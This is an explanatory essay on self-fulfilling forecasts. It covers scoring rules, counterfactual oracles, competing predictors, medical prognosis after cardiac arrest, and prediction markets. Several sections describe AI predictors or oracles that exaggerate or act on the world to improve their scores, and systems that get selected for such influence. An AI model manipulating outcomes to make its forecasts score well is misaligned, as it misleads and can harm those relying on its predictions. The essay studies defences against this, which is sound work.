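The play has only one fixed point, so a forecaster who wants to be honest can easily choose what to predict, but a different prediction would score better.

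| Forecast | Chance that results | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Here the expected score is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, which falls, and so improves, as the forecast *p* rises to 1. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing that the play is certain to sell out, even though it will then have a one in five chance of not doing so. This inaccurate forecast also makes the play 20 percentage points more likely to sell out than the honest forecast would have.

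If the forecaster exaggerates slightly and says 0.61 instead of 0.6, the chance rises to 0.605. The 0.005 gap between the forecast and the chance adds its square, 0.000025, to the expected score. But the outcome is now slightly more predictable, which lowers the score by 0.001025, about forty times as much. Near an honest forecast, the penalty for a small error is always much smaller than the gain from making the outcome more predictable.

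The effect is worse in the bank example. The outer fixed points, 10% and 90%, both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. The computer would get its best possible expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which would make the chance of a run 94.6%.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proved that choosing another proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. In one of Chan's two models of influence, the chance moves from its original value towards the forecast, as the play's does if its chance would have been 0.6 without any forecast. In the other, a confident forecast pulls the chance towards one-half, as when voters stay at home because they hear that their candidate is bound to win. In both models, unless the original chance is 0, one-half or 1, a forecaster can always expect a better score by reporting a slightly different number. This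 is true of every strictly proper rule, meaning a proper rule under which no other forecast ordinarily ties with the honest one.

Chan counts a forecast as honest only if it gives the chance before any forecast is published. That suits the play, where that chance is also the fixed point, but it is an odd standard for the election. If a candidate starts with a 90% chance, publishing "90%" reduces it to about 64% in Chan's second model. A forecast of about 78% would match the chance that results from publishing it. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear what should count as manipulation when any forecast will change the chance.

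Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point. They assume that the forecaster knows how forecasts affect the outcome and that whoever sets the scoring rule does not. They prove that for every strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which it is the only fixed point and yet another forecast scores better. Such situations aren't rare. If *f* is smooth and picked at random without favouring special cases, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is both honest and strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

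The theorem leaves out forecasts of 0 and 1, where honesty can still do best, as it does for Bob.

Weak influence limits the damage. Let *L* be the steepest slope of *f*, which is the most that the chance can move for each unit of change in the forecast. Under the Brier score, with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound comes to

|*p* − *f*(*p*)| ≤ *L* × |*p* − ½|

for the best-scoring forecast *p*. For the play, *L* is 0.5, so the forecast can't be more than 0.25 away from the chance it produces. The actual gap is 0.2. If *L* is below 1, the best-scoring forecast also lies within *L*/(1 − *L*) × |*p* − ½| of the single fixed point. For the play that allows a distance of 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4.

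If the slope were only 0.25 and the fixed point still 0.6, the best forecast would be 0.65 and the resulting chance 0.6125, an error a newspaper could tolerate. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated kinds of influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average straight-line distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced. These numbers come from toy models with simple linear influence, so they don't show how large the error would be for any real forecaster.

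### Seeking influence and being selected for it

So far the forecaster has influenced the play only by publishing a number, but suppose she can also buy tickets. If she has honestly forecast 0.6, her score will be 0.16 if the play sells out and 0.36 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, so she gains by buying the last few seats. Any forecast above one-half gives her a motive to make the event happen, and any forecast below one-half gives her a motive to prevent it, even if the forecast is honest. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier work on forecasters who manipulate the world after making their predictions.

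Some forecasters want a particular outcome for reasons other than their score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to influence people, and describes how firms whose predictions move many people can steer those people towards whatever is most profitable. A ticket agency, for example, might forecast a sell-out to sell tickets. The newspaper's forecaster has a motive to interfere even though she wants only a good score.

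A computer program might also exaggerate without having anything like a motive. The newspaper might try out ten programs, each on its own set of plays, and one might have a fault that turns every forecast above one-half into a 1. If all the plays respond to forecasts as the first one did, the faulty program will average about 0.20 and an honest one about 0.24. If the newspaper keeps the faulty program because it has the best score, it has selected for influence, even though the program contains no information about readers or bookings.

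If the public stopped seeing the forecasts, the faulty program would keep rounding up. A program that chose its forecasts by working out how readers would respond would stop exaggerating once it learned of the change. It would also exploit an opportunity to influence readers that no earlier program had encountered.

Ordinary training may produce neither kind. Developers usually train a predictor on past events, adjusting it to reduce its errors while the outcomes stay as they were. No adjustment takes account of what a different forecast would have done to the world. Rubi Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes four ways in which a trained system might influence outcomes for the sake of its score anyway:

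- it searches among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score;
- something other than the training adjustments selects it, such as competition between firms;
- it learned to predict from old data and carries on pursuing accuracy in a setting where it can affect the outcome;
- developers made it by some method that doesn't rely on such adjustments.

Hudson doesn't estimate how likely it is to happen in any of these ways. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an online essay about AI systems that only answer questions, is more pessimistic. It argues that a system that doesn't consider the effects of its own answers would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to make it more likely.

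### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

If readers' reactions cause the trouble, the newspaper could score only those forecasts that no reader sees. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked this out for an *oracle*, an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle writes down its answer, and a random device then decides whether to hide it.
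2. Usually the device doesn't hide it. The oracle gets a score of 0 whatever it said, its operators shut it down, and people read the answer.
3. Occasionally the device hides the answer. Nobody ever reads it, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and then the answer can't affect what happens. Its best policy is therefore to predict what will happen *if nobody reads the answer*. The oracle doesn't know in advance whether the device will hide its answer, so it gives the same answer on the days when people do read it.

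In a small experiment from the same paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company made its normal profit. If investors saw it, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. But for a company with a normal profit of 6, the network predicted 6, and once that forecast was public, the company made 7.8. The fixed point, the public forecast that would have come true, was 10.5.

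This remedy removes the motive to manipulate by changing the question, and sometimes the new question is better. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want self-defeating forecasts. A government that asks how many people will die in an epidemic wants to know how many would die if nobody acted on the answer, so that it can act to make the real number lower. The new question is less useful to an investor who wants to know next month's profits.

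It can also fail in more serious ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the device has hidden the first one's answer. The first oracle might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer, and the two oracles could fulfill each other's forecasts. The automatic scorer must also be impossible to manipulate, and people must make sure there is an outcome to score. If the question is whether a treatment will work, they must test the treatment when they haven't seen the answer.

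*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains the proposal in more familiar terms. The hidden answers are the system's training data, and choosing them at random guarantees that they don't differ systematically from the answers people will read. But the essay argues that Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs both safe and useful, because other safety problems remain. The remedy also assumes that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. For example, a forecaster who can buy tickets to make her forecast come true still has a reason to buy them when nobody has read it.

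*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. People then don't have to throw away real answers, but the method works only if the system plans with that imagined world rather than the real one.

### Changing the score

The newspaper might prefer to keep publishing every forecast and change how it pays. One of Chan's suggestions is to pay a flat fee and fine the forecaster if an audit catches her misreporting. She then gains nothing by making outcomes predictable, and her best way to avoid the fine is to report honestly.

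Adding the same audit to a proper scoring rule works less well. Suppose the expected fine for a forecast of *p* on the play is *k*/2 times the squared distance between *p* and 0.6. The forecaster then does best to say 0.7 when *k* = 1 and 0.61 when *k* = 10. Increasing *k* brings her forecast closer to 0.6 but never all the way there.

Either arrangement needs an auditor who can tell how far the forecast is from the truth, and a newspaper with such an auditor hardly needs a forecaster. An auditor might instead check the forecaster's notes to see whether she believed what she said. Chan thinks this could work for human experts, because a court can demand their documents, but says it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

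Oesterheld and colleagues show that if there are only two possible outcomes, and the designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts influence them, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as the designer wants to the outcome's probability once the forecast is made. These rules penalize errors much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Paying a human forecaster this way might mean offering millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. A program trained with such a rule might hardly learn to predict probabilities near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule that achieves this result has uneven penalties, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the designer demands more accuracy.

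Even that option isn't available when there are three or more outcomes. When the influence is weak, any proper scoring rule will still leave an error at least proportional to the influence's strength in some situations. So a newspaper that wants to know whether a play will sell out, half fill or flop can't make its forecaster reliably honest by changing how it pays her.

### Setting predictors against each other

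Scoring two forecasters against each other is more promising. If the newspaper pays each forecaster based on their own score minus the other's, neither gains by making the play more predictable, because that would raise both scores equally.

Hudson develops this idea for people who use forecasts to make decisions. Suppose a theatre has to choose between two plays, and asks a forecaster how likely each would be to sell out if the theatre put it on. These conditional questions give the forecaster a new way to interfere, even though the forecast for each play already takes the theatre's choice into account. In an example that Hudson takes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, the first option has a 50% chance of the good outcome and the second has a 25% chance. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster can expect a penalty of 0.69, because the theatre will choose the first play, which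 is as likely to sell out as not. If she says that the first play has only a 20% chance, the theatre will choose the second, and her false forecast will never be tested. Her forecast for the second play was honest, and her expected penalty falls to 0.56.

Now suppose there are two forecasters, and the theatre believes whichever of them is more optimistic about each play. If both say 20% for the first play, each can expect a net score of zero. But if one of them told the truth, the theatre would put on the first play, and the honest forecaster would beat the other by an expected 0.22.

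Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters in this kind of *zero-sum* competition, the theatre picks the play it would have picked if it had known the true chances, and all the forecasters report that play's chances honestly. They have no incentive to lie about the other plays, though small errors about those may go unpunished. Hudson also proves that no other kind of rule that treats all outcomes alike can do this. That restriction matters because a designer who could list every good and bad outcome in advance could reward the forecaster for the good ones.

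The main theorems make the strong assumption that every forecaster knows the true chances. The theatre must also describe its options in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks about restaurants without saying what he would order. A forecast that he won't enjoy his meal could come true by leading him to order something cheap. Two forecasters who both wanted the second play for some other reason could also tell the same lie about the first one without lowering either score.

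Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the decision. Networks trained without competition became better at predicting whatever the decision-maker chose. But their predictions of the results of the actions overall improved at first and then got worse, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. Networks trained in competition kept improving by both measures. Competition also removed much of the manipulation from networks that had already learned it. The competing forecasts came from a single network, so the experiment provides little evidence about rivals that learn from different information.

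### Choosing which forecast to make true

Even a perfectly honest computer would have to pick one of the three correct forecasts about the bank, and a proper scoring rule would tend to make it pick an extreme one. The Brier score is the same for a 10% chance of a run as for a 90% chance, although depositors would prefer the 10% chance.

Developers can avoid giving the predictor this choice by repeatedly updating it on the latest results. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the usual cycle, in which developers fit a model to their data, use it, and find that its use has changed the data. If they refit the model each time, taking the new data as given, it may settle at a fixed point. A forecast for the play would go from 0.5 to 0.55, 0.575 and so on towards 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend such training methods because the forecasts end up honest and nothing pushes the system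 towards one fixed point over another.

But the computer's first forecast still determines its final one. If it first gives the bank a 50% chance of failing, repeated updating will lower the forecast to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the forecast will rise to 90%, and the bank will probably fail because of an arbitrary starting number.

The AI researcher Abram Demski developed *fixed-point decision theory* with several others as a way to choose deliberately among predictions that would be accurate once made. It first rules out every set of probabilities that would be wrong once adopted, then selects the one with the best expected consequences from those that remain. The newspaper would then print 10%, because that is the accurate forecast that would be best for its readers.

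That division of labour is attractive because the forecaster never gives up accuracy for a better result, but it still gives the forecaster a kind of governing power. Nearly everyone prefers the bank to survive, but a pollster who had to choose between two self-fulfilling election forecasts with different winners would be deciding the election.

Demski's own doubts are about learning. A newspaper that always prints 90% will see runs about 90% of the time, and it can't learn from what it observes that 10% would have been just as accurate. Some fixed points are also unstable. If the newspaper aims for 60% but prints 62%, the chance of a run comes out slightly higher than 62%, and correcting the forecast to match moves it further from 60%. A good fixed point of this kind would be hard to find by trial and error and hard to keep.

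### What the readers know

Suppose the forecaster says the play is certain to sell out, a reader believes her, and it does sell out. The reader still didn't know beforehand that it would. The reader relied on the forecaster to report the demand for tickets, but the forecaster would have said the same about any play whose sales responded to forecasts in this way. The forecast could also easily have been wrong, since there was a one-in-five chance of unsold seats.

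A forecast of 0.6 could give the reader knowledge, though only of the chance. If the forecaster has worked out how readers will respond, and the reader trusts her to have done so, then the reader's grounds for the belief include what makes it true. But if a newspaper correctly forecasts a 90% chance of a run on a sound bank, a depositor who assumes that someone has found bad loans in the bank's books doesn't know the chance of a run, just as Temp doesn't know the temperature. The forecast is right because people like him will read it and queue to withdraw their money.

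People who read a counterfactual oracle's answer can learn what would have happened if they hadn't read it. An investor who takes 6 as a forecast of the actual profit will be wrong.

Some self-fulfilling forecasts do give their readers knowledge of the outcome. Suppose people in a town always go wherever the newspaper says the crowd will be. The newspaper predicts a crowd at the fountain at midnight on New Year's Eve, and nobody had any plans before it came out. A reader who understands the custom knows where the crowd will be, much as a passenger knows from a timetable when her train will leave. A visitor who assumes that a reporter asked people about their plans will also go to the right place, but without knowing that it is the right place.

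## Why a good track record proves little when predictions change outcomes

The newspaper's New Year's Eve forecasts would have come true wherever it had sent people, so even ten correct forecasts in a row are evidence only of how many people follow its advice. If the visitor came back every year for ten years and always found the crowd where the newspaper had predicted, he would probably still conclude that it employed excellent reporters, because such a record is usually good evidence of skill. King and Mertens observe in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a history of accuracy seems to recommend a predictor even when nobody can explain it.

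The visitor's mistake does him no harm, but a hospital that makes the same mistake about a prognosis may keep losing patients it could have saved.

### Forty correct predictions

Suppose a hospital uses a computer model to predict which comatose patients will die, and the model predicts death for 40 of them. With full treatment, 30 would die and 10 would live. The doctors trust the model and withdraw treatment from all 40, and all 40 die. According to the hospital's records, the model was right 40 times out of 40. If the doctors had given all 40 full treatment, it would have been right 30 times out of 40.

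*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) calls a self-fulfilling prophecy *transformative* if the outcome would otherwise have been different, and *operative* if the prediction brought about an outcome that would have happened anyway. Ten of the predictions here were transformative and 30 were operative, but nobody can tell from the records which were which. So even the 30 deaths that would have happened anyway are no evidence in the model's favour.

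Now suppose the doctors had continued treatment for eight of the 40, chosen at random. Six of the eight would probably have died and two would have lived, so the model would have been right 38 times out of 40. In general, if a model's predictions of death would be right a proportion *t* of the time under full treatment, and doctors withdraw treatment from a randomly chosen proportion *w* of the patients concerned, its recorded accuracy is

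*w* + (1 − *w*)*t*.

If *w* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.75, the result is 0.95. The eight patients who stayed on treatment would give the true figure of 75%, but only because they were chosen at random. Real doctors are more likely to continue treating the patients who seem to have the best chance, so those patients' outcomes are a poor guide to how the rest would have done.

Mistaken predictions of survival are easy to see. If the model predicts that another 60 patients will live, and six of them die despite full treatment, it was clearly wrong six times. Someone who adjusts the model to remove its known errors will therefore make it more pessimistic. If it predicted death for all 100 patients and the doctors acted on every prediction, its record would be perfect. Mertens and colleagues think that doctors' own judgement may also become more pessimistic, because doctors regularly meet patients who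 survived with terrible injuries after a hopeful prognosis, but never meet those who would have recovered despite a bleak prognosis.

Automation can make this worse. Each use of a test adds a patient's readings and outcome to the hospital's data, and developers may train the next model on those data. Mertens and colleagues warn that the new model will learn the old pattern of judgements, including the false predictions of death, and may amplify it.

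### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Doctors face real decisions like this when a patient remains in a coma after their heart has been restarted. After the first 24 hours, withdrawal of life support is the main cause of death among these patients. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, tried to estimate how many of those who died might have recovered.

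The study covered 2,391 cardiac arrest patients at a single American centre. 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 either met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died in ways that left it unclear whether they would have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have withheld some treatment from them too.

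Thirty-eight specialists reviewed these 1,431 deaths, usually with three or four specialists per case. They estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%), and all the reviewers did in 227 (16%). At least one put it at 10% or more in 203 cases, and all of them did in 18.

The 64% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it relies on the most optimistic reviewer of each case and a very low threshold. The typical estimate was below 1%. The reviewers also knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment, so their own experience had the same gap as the records. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes, and the reviewers typically gave them a better than even chance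 of recovery. That suggests the reviewers can recognize a clear recovery, but not that they can judge the chances of the patients who died.

Without such judgements, the records are consistent with almost any conclusion. About 26% of the patients are known to have done well, but the figure would have been 86% if all the uncertain cases would have recovered.

Another approach is to follow patients whose doctors keep treating them. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 such patients in eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after their cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn during the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning at worst a moderate disability.

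Goetze and colleagues looked at four standard signs of severe brain damage: missing eye reflexes, abnormal brain waves, no brain response to stimulation of a nerve in the arm, and a high blood level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release. A single sign in the first week could mislead, as five of the 29 patients who later did well and whose reflexes were on record had lacked eye reflexes. Combinations were more reliable. By day 14, 16 patients had at least two bad signs, and none of them did well. One patient with two bad signs in the first week recovered, but both signs had disappeared by the second week.

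Even if one in six such patients could recover, a group of only 16 would include no recoveries about one time in twenty. But Goetze and colleagues report that a Korean registry and an Italian study, both from settings where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment, also found no false alarms when two of the recommended signs were present. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recoveries during long-term follow-up of patients who stayed on life support despite poor findings and left hospital in a coma or unresponsive.

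Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients whom they had excluded because doctors had withdrawn life support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did badly under continued treatment, and clearly worse than those of patients who recovered. This is to be expected if doctors mostly withdrew treatment from people who could not have recovered. It isn't proof, because doctors saw the test results, which could still have influenced care after the fourth week.

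So when doctors wait and rely on several signs, most of their bleak prophecies are probably operative. Early decisions are more worrying. In the American study, about half the withdrawals on neurological grounds came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest. Elmer, Torres and colleagues (2016), in *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis*, estimated that withdrawal before 72 hours may be associated with about 2,300 deaths a year in the United States, and that nearly 1,500 of those patients might have recovered. These figures are extrapolations, and the reviewers in the 2025 study gave patients who died within 72 hours lower chances of recovery than the others. But that group would have included many people with failing organs, so we can infer little from it about patients whose treatment was withdrawn on neurological grounds.

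### Accurate models that harm patients

Coma is an extreme case because withdrawing life support nearly always brings about the predicted death. A prediction can hide the harm it does even if acting on it only makes the outcome more likely. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital reserves it for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though they are the people radiotherapy helps, because their tumours respond better to it.

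A common measure of a model's accuracy is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor got a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks patients correctly scores 1. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the change looks like this:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months | Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months | AUC |
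|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.71 |

The new policy costs 20 lives, and the model appears to have improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is no accident of the numbers. They consider a simple setting in which a model sorts patients into two groups, and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment never does harm and doctors now give it only to the group with the better forecast, the AUC cannot fall. Whether the patients gain or lose depends on what happened before. If everyone used to get the treatment, some people lose it. If nobody did, some people gain it. The AUC rises in both cases.

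A model's AUC can fall because the model is doing good. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, some of the predicted heart attacks never happen. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then stop using it.

Another check is whether the model is *calibrated*, meaning that among people to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. This can reveal that something has changed, but not whether the change was for the better. In the table, a model calibrated on the old patients would give people with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, but only 20% of them would now survive. The model would be just as badly calibrated if treatment had raised their survival to 60%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it made no difference to anybody's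 chances, because either doctors treat patients as they did before or the changes in treatment have no effect.

The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent patients. The retrained model would give people with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival and be right. The hospital would then have a calibrated model with a higher AUC than the old one, and no one could tell from its recent figures that another 20 people could have lived.

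Courts can make a similar mistake. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen discuss defendants whom a risk assessment classifies as likely to reoffend. If a court sends such a defendant to prison and he later commits another crime, mainly because of what prison did to him, the classification was correct but for the wrong reason.

### Planting a false expectation

A doctor's prognosis can come true both because she bases it on real signs of illness and because it influences what happens to the patient. Experimenters can rule out foresight by giving people an expectation that has no basis. If that expectation still comes true more often than it would by chance, it must have influenced the outcome.

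In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson led teachers at an American elementary school to believe that certain pupils were about to have an intellectual growth spurt. The researchers had actually picked those pupils at random. By the end of the year, the chosen pupils had made greater gains on average than their classmates (*Pygmalion in the Classroom*, 1968).

Researchers have long argued about how much teachers' expectations affect pupils. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are typically small. They found that the effects are more likely to fade than to build up, though they may be powerful for pupils from stigmatized groups. It remained unclear whether teachers' expectations affect intelligence, or whether they do more harm than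 good overall.

The book chapter *Teacher Expectations* gathers the quantitative studies of expectations that teachers formed for themselves. The effects ranged from 0 to 0.4, with most between 0.10 and 0.20. If these figures are correlations, an effect of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in pupils' results.

Jussim and Harber also concluded that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well has usually seen the pupil's work. So the mere possibility of influence doesn't show that influence produced a good record. Rosenthal and Jacobson could detect influence because they chose the pupils at random, but an ordinary teacher's forecasts could match her pupils' marks either because she judged the pupils well or because her expectations affected them.

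In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran an online music market where 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They inverted the popularity shown for the songs, so that the least popular appeared to be the favourites. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inversion did not last across the whole market, partly because the very best songs recovered.

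*Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* reports an earlier experiment in which some of the 14,341 participants could see which songs others had downloaded and some could not. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict, yet the best songs rarely did poorly. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests how a good song might recover from a bad start. Many people pick whatever is popular, but if enough others choose what they think is best, their choices give later people a reason to do the same.

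Listeners could recover from the false rankings because they could still hear the songs. A teacher who has been misled about a pupil's potential still sees his work. In both cases people keep getting evidence that doesn't depend on the prediction, so they can correct a false one. But once doctors have withdrawn life support, they get no further evidence about whether the patient would have woken.

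### Bets and the records that settle them

People who bet on events may have an even stronger motive to interfere than forecasters who want a good score. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price works as a rough forecast. A trader with 10,000 shares in an event that has a 5% chance of happening would receive $500 on average, but $10,000 if she made the event certain. If she cares only about money and won't get caught, it would be worth spending up to $9,500 to do so. If the event already had a 90% chance, it would be worth spending only up to $1,000.

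A trader can gain most by bringing about something that almost nobody expects. Afterwards she will seem to have been right when the whole market was wrong, which is normally a sign of an exceptional forecaster.

She might also tamper with whatever settles the bet. Suppose traders are betting on whether the air at an airport will reach 30 degrees, and the market goes by one thermometer there. If she warms the thermometer with a hairdryer while the air stays at 27, she wins the bet, but the forecast about the air is still false. She has changed only the record, like the extra police patrols that raised recorded crime.

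By contrast, if she has bet that the mayor will mention bicycles at a public meeting, she can send a friend to ask him about cycle lanes. When he answers, he really does mention bicycles. A second thermometer would expose the hairdryer, but every recording of the meeting would show the mayor mentioning bicycles. To catch her, an investigator would have to find out why the friend asked.

### Separating foresight from influence

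The simplest way to test a prediction is to withhold it from anyone who might act on it. A hospital can run a new model on its patients, hide the model's output from the treating doctors, and compare the predictions with what happens. Training a system on forecasts that nobody reads relies on the same idea.

Hiding the model's predictions from doctors helps less than one might hope, because the doctors still have their other tests. Suppose that, without the model, they withdraw treatment from half of the 40 patients, more or less at random. By the earlier formula, the hidden model's predictions of death will be right 87.5% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. The difference comes from patients who died because doctors withdrew treatment based on the older tests. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for the test of the brain's response to nerve stimulation,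 and recommend allowing for such errors when assessing a new test.

Withholding results can also hurt the patient. Brain-wave recordings made for a new model may reveal seizures that doctors could treat. Mertens and colleagues think that in such cases the doctors should see the recording and the researchers should remove the patient from the study's data. They cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies of neurological prognosis reported keeping results from the treating doctors.

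Some trials try to limit the influence of a prognosis by controlling who makes it and when. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes a trial in which an outside doctor makes the prognosis at least 72 hours into the trial, without knowing which treatment the patient has received, and gives no advice about withdrawing life support. With a few exceptions, doctors may not withdraw life support before then. This prevents hasty decisions, but the prognosis can still be self-fulfilling afterwards.

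A more powerful test is to randomize the action. If the hospital chose 20 of the 40 patients by lot and kept them on full treatment, about five would live, showing that about a quarter of the model's predictions of death were wrong. But hardly anyone would defend drawing lots to decide whether to withdraw life support. Even continuing treatment for everyone would be hard to justify as an experiment. Mertens and colleagues point out that if the prediction is credible, the researchers may be condemning a patient to the kind of life he and his family wanted to avoid.

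van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing access to the model instead. In a *cluster-randomized trial*, some doctors or hospitals get the model and others, chosen at random, do not, and researchers compare how their patients fare. If 40 similar patients went to a hospital without the model and received full treatment, about 30 would die instead of 40. The trial would reveal the harm even though nobody could say which ten people the model had cost their lives. It measures what happens when people use the predictions, which is usually what a hospital most needs to know. Scales, Golan and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Appropriate Neurologic Prognostication after Cardiac Arrest*, used a version called a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups adopt a new practice one after another in random order, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison.

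This is easier to defend than randomizing individual patients, because doctors remain free to treat each person as they think best. But if the model is harmful, some patients will suffer before the researchers find out, so someone has to watch the results and be ready to stop the trial. There is little to object to when less is at stake. For example, a newspaper could print its forecasts for a randomly chosen half of the season's plays and see whether the other half sold as well as predicted.

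If researchers can't randomize, they can look for places where people don't act on the predictions. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* notes that some studies come from countries or communities that do not accept limits on treatment for cultural, legal or religious reasons. Researchers there can follow patients with a poor prognosis without asking doctors to change their usual practice. But intensive care may be worse in one country than another, and doctors who expect a patient to die may put less effort into treating him even if they never withdraw life support, so the prediction can still affect the outcome.

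Chance occasionally provides a comparison that would be unethical to set up as an experiment. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions documented cases in which doctors delayed withdrawing life support to arrange organ donation, and the patients survived and recovered well. These recoveries are strong evidence that some bleak predictions would have been transformative. They don't show how many, because medical journals are unlikely to report a delay that ends in the expected death.

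## What happens to inquiry when the world is fitted to existing opinions

Researchers who hide a forecast or draw lots already suspect that the forecast might influence the outcome. Ana, who has no such suspicion, has read that coffee grounds keep slugs off lettuces, and her credence in this hypothesis is 0.6. To test it, she spreads coffee grounds around a bed of lettuces and waits a month. The lettuces have a 90% chance of surviving if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false.

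If the lettuces survive, the standard Bayesian rule raises her credence to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82.

If slugs eat them, it lowers her credence to about 0.18.

Suppose that Ana's friend knows she expects the lettuces to survive, and wants her to be right. Every night he climbs over the fence and picks off the slugs. The lettuces are certain to survive whether or not coffee grounds do anything, so the 0.9 and the 0.3 in the formula both become 1, and the result is 0.6. If Ana knew what her friend was doing, she should be exactly as confident after the test as before it.

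Since she doesn't know about the friend's visits, her credence rises to 0.82. If she repeats the test in four more beds and the friend keeps coming, it will reach 0.997, whether or not coffee grounds work. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about what would have happened to the lettuces if the hypothesis were false.

The friend has made her belief that these lettuces will survive come true, but he can't change what coffee grounds do to slugs. People often predict a specific result to learn about something more general, and if someone guarantees the result, it no longer counts as evidence. This matters less when Ana only wants to know whether the café is open. If she finds it open at eight, she can be sure that it is, though not that it would have been without her friend.

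Suspicion would only partly protect her. If she thought there was an even chance that somebody was removing the slugs, surviving lettuces would raise her credence to 0.69 instead of 0.82. Eaten lettuces would still lower it to 0.18, because slugs could eat them only if nobody was interfering. But she will never see eaten lettuces as long as the friend comes every night to remove the slugs.

Her neighbour Ben has a credence of only 0.2 that coffee grounds work. He expects slugs to eat his lettuces, so the friend carries Ana's slugs over to his garden. After five ruined beds, Ben's credence is almost zero. An honest experiment would probably have brought their views closer, but now each is nearly certain that the other is wrong, and each has a perfect record as evidence.

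### Frozen beliefs

Ana will probably stop testing at this point. Peirce argued in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) that inquiry starts with doubt, an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and ends with belief, a calm state that they cling to. He thought that writing down a question wasn't enough to start an inquiry. It takes "a real and living doubt", and people stop thinking about the subject once that doubt has gone.

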